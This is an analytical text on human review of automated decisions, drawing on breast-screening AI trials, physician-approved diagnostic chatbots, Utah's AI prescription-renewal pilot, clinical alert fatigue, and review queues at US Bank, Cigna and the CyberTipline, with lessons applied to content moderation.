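AI companies seldom publish what happened after a reviewer's decision. Medical researchers can often check whether a decision was right by following patients until a test or a later illness reveals the answer. Clinical studies therefore contain some of the best evidence on how to divide work between software and people.

### One reader or two in breast screening

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists separately examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and some cases then go to a consensus meeting. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, and the programmes are short of radiologists.

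The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could choose the mammograms that need a second reader. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the mammograms that the software rated as low or intermediate risk, and two read the high-risk ones. The software also supported the radiologists' decisions as they read.

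The trial has produced three analyses, which Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews together. The final one is by Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The recall and false-positive rates below come from the first 80,033 women, and the other figures from the full trial:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
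|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do. Each mammogram had about 1.1 readings on average instead of 2, so roughly one in ten had a second reader.

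Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. They matter because software could find more slow-growing tumours and still miss dangerous ones. The researchers decided in advance that the AI-supported method would pass if it did not raise the interval cancer rate by 20% or more. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The method passed narrowly, but the trial does not show that it reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as an established reduction, although the two groups had about 82 and 93 interval cancers.

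Sánchez adds that none of the three analyses measured breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Because the software did more than choose the number of readers, the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from that choice.

An interval cancer can occur even when no one misread the mammogram. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later had an interval cancer, and found visible signs in 31%. The other 69% looked normal even in hindsight, so a more careful reader would not have helped. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a study of 46 cancers, radiologists classed 17% as misses and another 22% as having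 slight but significant signs.

### A system that chooses between the model and the doctor

In MASAI, a person reads every mammogram, but CoDoC, a system Google researchers published in 2023, lets the AI decide some cases alone. It applies learning to defer (explained in an earlier section) to medical records. Dvijotham and colleagues describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*.

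CoDoC does not require retraining the diagnostic model, and for each past case it needs only the model's score, the clinician's decision and the true outcome, not the image. From these records, it estimates whether the model or clinicians were more accurate at each score. Suppose that for scores between 0.3 and 0.6, clinicians were right in 90% of past cases and the model in 75%, while for scores below 0.1, the model was right in 99.8% and clinicians in 99%. CoDoC would send new cases scoring between 0.3 and 0.6 to clinicians and leave those below 0.1 to the model.

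On records from British breast screening, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives than double reading without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial AI products tested.

These results come from old records, in which clinicians had read every case. In a live system, clinicians would see only the cases that CoDoC passed on, and would know that the model had not been trusted with them. They might read those cases more carefully or just differently, and old records cannot show which.

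Later experiments give some support to dividing cases between people and AI rather than having people use AI advice. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists an AI's predictions for chest X-rays and found no improvement on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own observations. The researchers concluded that it was usually better to give a case to either the AI or the radiologist than to both. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the trial used only six cases, but it shows that people do not necessarily improve when they use a model that outperforms them.

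Screening programmes have been more cautious than CoDoC. In a German study of nationwide screening (Eisemann and colleagues, 2025), software marked many mammograms as probably normal, but radiologists still decided every case. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women when they used it. Because the radiologists chose when to use the software, the two groups of women may have differed in other ways.

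### A doctor approves the AI's advice

A different arrangement gives the AI most of the work but none of the final decisions. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a Google system called guardrailed AMIE, which works in these steps:

1. The AI interviews the patient by text, but may not give a diagnosis or recommend treatment.
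2. A second AI component checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain such advice.
3. A third component writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient.
4. A doctor reads the note and the interview, edits what needs changing, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The system withholds all advice until a doctor approves it. The patient has to wait, but the doctor can review the advice at any time, so the service does not need a doctor on duty during every interview.

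An AI interviewed actors playing patients in 60 invented cases. For comparison, 20 early-career doctors and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same restrictions. Experienced doctors then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them. They sent the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases, compared with 93.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 80% for the early-career doctors. A review took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

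The benefit of the review itself is less clear. Doctors acting as independent raters compared the notes before and after editing, and judged that the edits improved the AI's diagnosis in about four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. They approved of the reviewing doctor's decision in only half of the AI's cases, and their main objection was that the doctor had not edited the note properly.

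Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the reviewers and the raters wanted different things from a note, since some reviewers edited for brevity or billing. The reviewers also consistently corrected details that the AI had made up. The 93.3% acceptance rate shows none of this, so an operator whose reviewers approve nearly everything cannot tell from that rate alone whether review helps, harms or makes no difference.

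The early-career doctors were also at a disadvantage, because doctors normally give advice during a consultation and these ones had no training in holding it back. Their results are weak evidence of how they would do in their usual work.

The paper also describes two services with other forms of oversight. Mo is a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner has to rate each of its replies within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. This catches mistakes sooner but limits the number of conversations to what the available doctors can follow. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India. If it cannot answer, nurse-midwives vote on a reply, which also improves its future answers.

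Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version of AMIE with 100 real patients before their appointments at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched each chat live, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress. No chat had to be stopped, but with only 100 chats, the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%. The patient's own doctor then received the transcript. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, these doctors reported having had no chance to read it before the appointment, so this planned check did not always take place.

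### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, the US state of Utah has let an AI system take part in renewing prescriptions under a temporary exemption from state rules. Doctronic's system covers about 190 common drugs and costs the patient $4 per renewal. It checks the patient's prescription history, asks about side effects and other medicines, then recommends a renewal or passes the request to a doctor. It may not prescribe a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

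Doctors' checks are meant to become lighter in three phases. Healthesystems' *Utah Launches AI Prescription Renewal Pilot Program for Chronic Conditions* (2026) gives the numbers in the contract:

| Phase | Cases | Doctor's check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | The rest of the pilot | 5–10% of cases each month |

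Unlike some other accounts, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* puts the first phase at 250 prescriptions for each class of drug, rather than 250 patients in total. The difference matters because 250 patients would provide little more than one renewal per drug on average. Even across all drugs, 250 cases are few. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, doctors would have only a 22% chance of seeing at least one dangerous renewal among 250, and a 63% chance among the next 1,000.

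Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the program's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations. If the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved the renewal. The AI passed the other 28% of requests to a doctor. In 31% of the escalations made on medical grounds, the doctor thought the AI had been too cautious.

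The second doctor did not look at renewals that the first had approved, so the second check could only raise the agreement rate and could not show whether the first doctor had approved some too readily. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. Still, reviewing live cases gave the state a more useful figure than it had at the launch, when Doctronic's evidence included a 99.2% match with doctors' treatment plans in 500 urgent care cases, a different task from renewing prescriptions.

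After three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic used a published risk scale to analyse the cases in which its AI and the doctors disagreed, and reported that none posed more than a minor-to-moderate risk. But doctors were checking every renewal, so these results show that the AI was safe with their review, not how safe it would be alone. The office also had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited.

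In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after it began. The state refused, saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). The American College of Physicians (2026) also objected, arguing in June that agreement with doctors does not by itself make a tool safe to use alone. It wants independent evidence on whether the AI misses important problems and whether it treats some groups of patients worse.

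After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase. By October, Utah's programme also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). In its slides for the licensing board, *Healthcare AI*, the state mentions about 40 more proposals and asks the board to help evaluate them.

### Alerts that clinicians override

Hospital software also refers decisions to people through alerts, for example when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. An alert interrupts a doctor or nurse who is busy with something else, instead of waiting in a queue until someone is free. The doctor or nurse can usually override it with a click.

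Clinicians override most drug safety alerts. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found override rates between 49% and 96% across studies. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined a sample of overrides by American outpatient clinicians and judged about half appropriate. A high override rate can therefore mean that clinicians are ignoring good alerts or that the software is producing bad ones.

Bad alerts also make people less likely to act on good ones, which is known as alert fatigue. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one during the same visit.

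Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false, or about seven false alarms for each correct one. That ratio is slightly worse than the one for the classifier in the running example. Individual clinicians could not easily have noticed the problem, because each saw one patient's alert at a time.

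Removing alerts can make the remaining ones more effective. Suppose two rules each produce 50 alerts a day, with 20 correct alerts from the first rule and two from the second. If clinicians act on 40% of correct alerts, they catch about nine problems a day. If the hospital switches off the second rule and clinicians then act on 60% of correct alerts, they catch 12, even though the software no longer warns them about two problems.

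In a Dutch trial of nine intensive care units and nearly 10,000 patients, Bakker and colleagues (2024) switched off drug interaction alerts that experts considered unimportant in intensive care. With fewer alerts, clinicians gave 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations.

Hospitals can also make an alert harder to override, but this can harm patients. In a trial by Strom and colleagues (2010), an alert made it almost impossible for doctors to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with a certain antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order in 57% of cases, compared with 14% in the comparison group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed necessary treatment for four patients.

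### When the AI's advice is wrong

Several experiments have measured how much incorrect advice misleads clinicians. In one that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The drop is probably smaller in ordinary work, because real systems make far fewer mistakes and no patient's health depended on the answers in the experiment.

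People can also be misled when the AI flags nothing. Ten British screening radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. They typically found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they read without it, but only 39% when they read with it. This matters for triage as in MASAI, where a low-risk rating also means that no second radiologist reads the mammogram. MASAI's interval cancer results suggest that any such effect was too small to cancel out the benefits.

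Training does not reliably protect clinicians from being misled by AI. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

Using AI for a long time may also weaken people's skills. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study compared only three months on either side of the change, so a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

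Some screening studies therefore introduce the AI's result only after the radiologist has made a judgment. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score could send the case to a consensus meeting even if neither had found anything. In the German study, the software prompted radiologists to look again when they had judged a highly suspicious mammogram normal. These prompts led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers.

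### What content reviewers can borrow

MASAI varies the number of readers with the risk. A content service could do the same by saving second opinions for cases in which the first reviewer wants to block. In the running example, reviewers who are wrong 10% of the time would propose about 1,310 blocks a day. Suppose a second person checks only those, a third settles any disagreement, and their errors are independent:

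| | Reviews a day | Wrong blocks | Flagged violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer for every flag | 5,895 | 500 | 90 |
| Second reviewer for proposed blocks | 7,740 | 95 | 98 |
| Two reviewers for every flag | 12,850 | 140 | 25 |

Checking only the proposed blocks prevents four in five wrong blocks and increases the number of reviews by less than a third. It does not catch violations that the first reviewer cleared, so for threats to life, the second reviewer should check the cleared cases instead. In both cases, the operator should mix in some cases with the opposite decision so that the second reviewer cannot guess what the first one decided.

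Staged release, as in Utah, suits new classifiers and new rules. The service can first have people approve every action in advance, then review every action afterwards, and finally review only a random sample. A large service can complete these phases much faster than Utah. The running example produces 5,895 flags a day, so reviewers could check 1,000 proposed blocks within a day or two. If none were wrong, the true share of wrong blocks would probably be below 0.3%. The service should decide in advance which results would require a return to the previous phase, and repeat the first phase after a major update.

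The closest equivalent to an interval cancer is a user whom reviewers cleared but who later did serious harm. An operator can search for these users every few months and have someone reread their original conversations, mixed with those of cleared users who did no harm so that the reader does not know the outcome. If warning signs were visible, reviewers need better training or more time. If they were not, as in most of the Swiss interval cancers, the operator needs different information, such as the user's other conversations.

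The Dutch alert trial suggests that if reviewers confirm only 1% of the flags for a minor rule, switching off those flags may improve decisions on the others.

### Where the comparison fails

Doctors often find out later whether a decision was right. In breast screening, further tests usually show that a woman recalled by mistake is healthy, and a missed tumour usually grows until someone finds it. No test can show whether a message was a threat or a joke, so content services mostly have to compare one person's opinion with another's. Decisions about fraud are easier to check because victims complain and banks trace payments.

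Doctors can't always be certain of a diagnosis either. In the Boston study, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, taken from patients' charts eight weeks later, in 90% of cases. But no test had confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, so if the doctor and AMIE made the same mistake, AMIE's answer would count as correct.

Clinical reviewers also have more training and authority than moderators. A doctor who approves AMIE's message takes responsibility for the advice, could lose their licence, and can call the patient back with more questions. A moderator may have a few weeks of training and a few minutes per case, and usually cannot ask the user anything. A moderation team may therefore be unable to match doctors' results. Moderators are also unlikely to do better than the experienced radiologists who followed wrong suggestions.

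Spammers and scammers keep changing their content to avoid detection, a problem that software for detecting tumours does not face. Prescription renewals are a partial exception among clinical uses, because some patients will lie to obtain a drug. Testers hired to attack Doctronic's system found possible weaknesses, and Utah limits the danger by excluding controlled substances from the pilot. A content service cannot limit its risk in the same way, because it has to enforce the rules that people most want to break. A monthly check of 5–10% of cases may be enough for blood pressure tablets, but a spammer who found a gap in a filter could use it thousands of times before the next check.

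## Review queues in banking, insurance and child protection

Banks, insurers and child protection services also use software to pick out cases for people to check, and a shortage of people can affect the results as much as the software does. US Bank limited the number of its money-laundering alerts to match its staffing. Doctors at the health insurer Cigna reportedly signed off on denials in about a second each. American investigators of child abuse material receive far more reports than they can assess. These problems may not show up in ordinary queue figures. Cigna's turnaround was extremely fast, and most of the cases US Bank missed never entered a queue.

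### How US Bank capped its alerts

American banks must notify the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, of transactions they have reason to suspect involve crime. Software flags unusual transactions, and an investigator decides whether an alert justifies a suspicious activity report. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how US Bank restricted this process from at least 2009 to 2014.

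The bank set its software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, instead of investigating every alert above a certain level of risk. It also capped alerts from the six busiest of its 22 detection rules. Another setting stopped new alerts about any account that had produced one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. In June 2013, the software flagged the wire transfers of more than 57,000 customers, some of whom may have been counted twice, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100.

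The caps allowed the bank to employ fewer investigators. It had about 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. Its anti-money-laundering officer had warned in 2009 that the staff were "stretched dangerously thin".

The bank knew it was missing suspicious transactions, because from 2007 its staff had tested samples of alerts just below the thresholds. In November 2011, they calculated that an average of 50% of the transactions tested over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp For Violations*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, reports results of more than 25% and up to 80%. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. Managers also hid the caps from its main regulator.

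A new compliance officer later ordered the bank to stop generating a fixed number of score-based alerts. The bank switched to a fixed score threshold, chosen to produce about the same 500 alerts a month. A threshold that appears to reflect a judgement about risk can therefore be set by how many alerts staff can review.

When the bank reviewed several past six-month periods, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 late reports, covering more than $700 million. The alert limits accounted for 1,528 of those reports. About one in eleven of the additional alerts led to a report, compared with 50% in the earlier tests. Those tests had covered cases just below the limits, where suspicious activity was probably most common, so the bank could not have applied the 50% rate to everything it had suppressed.

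If each additional alert had taken two hours, the total would have been about 48,000 hours, or roughly 70 more investigators for six months. At $100,000 a year each, 70 investigators would have cost $35 million over five years. The bank and its parent company agreed to pay $528 million in the criminal case and another $70 million to FinCEN, although part of this was for failing to report one customer, an illegal payday lender. FinCEN later fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine, $450,000.

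### Testing below the threshold

US Bank's test also works for content classifiers. In the earlier staff shortage, the running example had reviewers for only 1,100 cases a day, so the service allowed 1,600 flagged conversations that it would normally have reviewed. Each had an 8% chance of breaking a rule. An operator that did not know this figure could find it as follows:

1. Choose a strip of scores just below the point where review begins, here the one containing the 1,600 conversations.
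2. Draw a random sample from the strip, for example 400 conversations over several days.
3. Mix the sample with ordinary cases, so that reviewers do not know which ones the system would have allowed.
4. Have a second person check each violation they find, because reviewers' mistakes would otherwise inflate such a low share.
5. Calculate the share of violations. If 32 of the 400 are violations, the share is 8%, with an interval from about 5.3% to 10.7%.
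6. Compare the share with the break-even point. With the example costs, a review is worthwhile above 5%, so the threshold is too high.
7. Test the next strip down, and stop when the share falls below the break-even point.

The first round of reviews takes about 27 hours. It shows that, without enough reviewers, the service misses 128 violations a day in this score range. Reviewing all 1,600 conversations would require at least 28 more employees. Managers can decide whether to pay for them, but they can't claim that the lower-scoring conversations contain nothing important.

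An operator can test a blocking threshold the same way, by sampling the automatic blocks with the lowest scores and counting the harmless ones. Neither test finds mistakes far from the threshold, such as a violation that the classifier scored at 0.01, so the operator needs a random audit to find those.

US Bank's caps differed from the congestion price recommended earlier. An operator that uses a congestion price should count the cases it turns away, but US Bank kept its caps for years, stopped measuring what they missed and concealed them. It also had a legal duty to report suspicious transactions, so it was not free to accept missed reports to save on wages, as a content service might.

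### Transactions outside the system at TD Bank

TD Bank's American business pleaded guilty in October 2024 to failures in its money-laundering controls and faced penalties of about $3 billion. According to the US Justice Department, the bank held down compliance spending under what managers called a "flat cost paradigm". Between January 2018 and April 2024, its automated system left 92% of transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

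US Bank's software had flagged many of the transactions that nobody investigated, but TD Bank's system did not check most domestic electronic payments or cheques. Those transactions had no score, so testing transactions just below the threshold would not have found them. US Bank also left some transactions unmonitored. It let people without accounts send money from its branches through a large transfer company, and did not run those transfers through its monitoring software. It later filed 431 late reports on six months of transfers through that company.

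A content service might leave voice messages or a newly added language unchecked by its classifier in the same way. To find such gaps, it needs a list of everything users can send, showing which system checks each kind. It should also compare the number of items sent with the number scored, since a low flag rate means little if the classifier scored only 8% of the traffic.

### Denials in about a second at Cigna

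Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the treatment on a doctor's bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the diagnosis is on Cigna's list for that treatment, the software pays the claim. If not, it sends the claim to one of the company's doctors for denial.

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims. Former employees said the doctors signed off on denials in batches without opening patient files.

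At ten minutes each, the same 300,000 decisions would have taken 50,000 hours. If each doctor spent 1,380 hours a year on cases, the figure used earlier, Cigna would have needed about 217 doctors for those two months. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, told ProPublica that manual review would be inefficient and would mean hiring many more doctors.

The low cost of review also changed which claims Cigna denied. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small bills. Once a denial cost almost nothing, refusing small claims saved money for whoever was paying. Cigna added a nerve test to the list after estimating in 2014 that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial.

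Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed one for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna rejected his first appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is simple software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that patients have already received the treatment, and that doctors in its network should not bill them for a denied claim. Cigna also said that the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, that a doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and that the savings go to employers and other clients.

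These points limit the likely harm, but they do not show that the denials were correct. A 94% payment rate does not show how many of the other 6% Cigna should have paid. Cigna could estimate that by having doctors read the full files for a random sample of denials. If the task is only to match codes, a doctor who looks at the same codes for a second adds a signature but no further check.

### What the courts have decided so far

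Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), the judge wrote that Cigna's doctors allegedly could not provide oversight at 1.2 seconds per claim. A judge has to assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true at that stage, so this was not a finding of fact.

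In the same ruling, the judge dismissed complaints about PxDx from three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, because Cigna presented evidence that it had not used the system on their insurance claims. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), legal claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition went ahead for at least some of the other plaintiffs. Cigna (2025) still denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an algorithm.

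By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages in the case, and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the California plaintiffs asked on 30 October to represent a class of 3 million people. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

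A lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns staff who allegedly had little freedom to disagree with software. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from the critical newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, describes a tool that predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient needs. In 2023, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool wanted stays kept within 1% of the prediction, and staff who missed this target risked discipline. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but that only 0.2% of patients appealed. If so, appeals corrected fewer than two denials in every thousand. More time per case would have made little difference if staff had to agree with the software.

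### Laws that require a doctor's judgement

In California, only a licensed physician or another competent licensed health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. A state law in force since January 2025 adds that an AI tool may not make that decision.

An early version of the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) would have barred insurers from using AI to deny a claim on any ground involving medical judgement. The main rule in the final text, in force since 1 July 2026, does not mention AI. It requires a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. According to a fact sheet from the Arizona Legislature, the same applies when an insurer refuses to approve treatment in advance.

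*Keeping Healthcare Human* (Arizona Medical Association, 2026) presents the law as a safeguard against AI making the final decision. The law's wording is broader than that, which may work better because an insurer cannot avoid it by arguing that its software only matches codes. The law also lets insurers approve claims automatically, so doctors spend their time on the decisions that can hurt patients.

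The rule sets no minimum review time, so a doctor could open a file, glance at it and sign. Regulators would need evidence of what reviewers do. Records of how long each review takes would help, and Cigna already recorded how many PxDx cases each doctor closed every month. An insurer could also mix a few claims that it knows it should pay into the proposed denials, and a doctor who denies all of them is not exercising independent judgement.

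Real review would make denying small claims expensive again, so insurers might go back to paying some of them. State insurance laws generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims from their own funds, so Arizona's rule leaves out many Americans.

### Reports of child abuse material

American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but does not require them to search for it. The nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives the reports through its CyberTipline, adds what information it can, and forwards them to police in the United States and abroad.

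NCMEC counted 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. The drop was partly due to a new way of bundling reports about the same viral incident. The 2024 reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents. The 2024 report count averages about 56,000 a day.

Grossman, Pfefferkorn, Thiel and colleagues at Stanford interviewed 66 people from platforms, police forces, NCMEC and other organisations for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024). They found that officers struggled with the volume of reports and also could not tell which to investigate first, because a report that would lead to a child in danger could look just like one that would lead nowhere.

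The researchers traced this to several causes. Many platforms left out useful details about the user or the file, or did not mark a picture as a widely shared meme. NCMEC had trouble competing with technology companies for engineers, which slowed improvements to its systems. Legal limits on opening files also contributed.

The US Constitution restricts searches by the government, and a federal appeals court has treated the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) as part of the government for this purpose. Unless a platform states that an employee looked at a file, NCMEC generally cannot open it, and police may need a warrant to do so. Courts disagree about whether an automatic match with a known image is enough to let police open the file without a warrant.

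A platform that reports files automatically can therefore save its own reviewers' time but take up more of the police's. Suppose it sends 10,000 files that nobody has viewed. Its staff could have checked them in 167 hours, at one minute each. If police want to open 1,000 of them and each warrant takes two hours, they spend 2,000 hours on warrants alone. But viewing the files exposes employees to disturbing material, so the platform should weigh that harm as well as the time.

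NCMEC classified about half of the reports from companies in 2022 as having enough information for police to consider. The rest lacked information or concerned viral material that it had already seen many times. The Stanford researchers heard estimates that about 5% to 8% of reports in the United States led to an arrest. A good report may not lead to an arrest because police may lack the time to investigate it.

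### AI and reports that nobody can use

CyberTipline reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had sent the vast majority of the 2025 reports after scanning data collected for training its models, so most of that year's increase did not come from people making new images with AI. Amazon gave no details of where the material came from, and the head of the CyberTipline said that police could not act on the reports. Amazon said it would rather report too much than miss a case.

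Realistic AI-generated images create different work for investigators, who may have to establish whether the child in an image exists before deciding whether anyone needs rescuing. The Stanford researchers warned that a large increase in such images could overwhelm a system already struggling to find real victims.

AI companies are also sending more reports. OpenAI sent 947 in the first half of 2024, 75,027 in the first half of 2025 and 126,597 in the first half of 2026. Growth in use and better detection may explain much of the increase, and the totals do not show how many reports helped the police.

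A platform has little reason to hold back a doubtful report, because it can face a large fine for knowingly failing to report abuse material, while someone else pays to assess useless reports. Under the earlier cost rule, any suspicion justifies a report if the sender pays nothing for the review. Banks face a similar incentive and filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year.

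The harm from missing an abused child is so great that even a weak report may deserve attention, but investigators have limited hours. If they can open 100 reports a day and each has a 30% chance of leading to a victim, they find about 30 victims a day. If a platform adds 900 reports with a 1% chance each, and investigators can't tell the weaker reports from the stronger ones, they find about four victims in the same 100 reviews.

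The platform could also keep sending as many reports but mark the strong ones, so that investigators can open those first and still find about 30 victims. Each report should therefore include the classifier's score, whether an employee viewed the file, and what the platform knows about the user and the source. Police and NCMEC can help by telling each platform which reports proved useful. The platform could then use those results to set its reporting threshold, which it can't do from the number of reports it sends.
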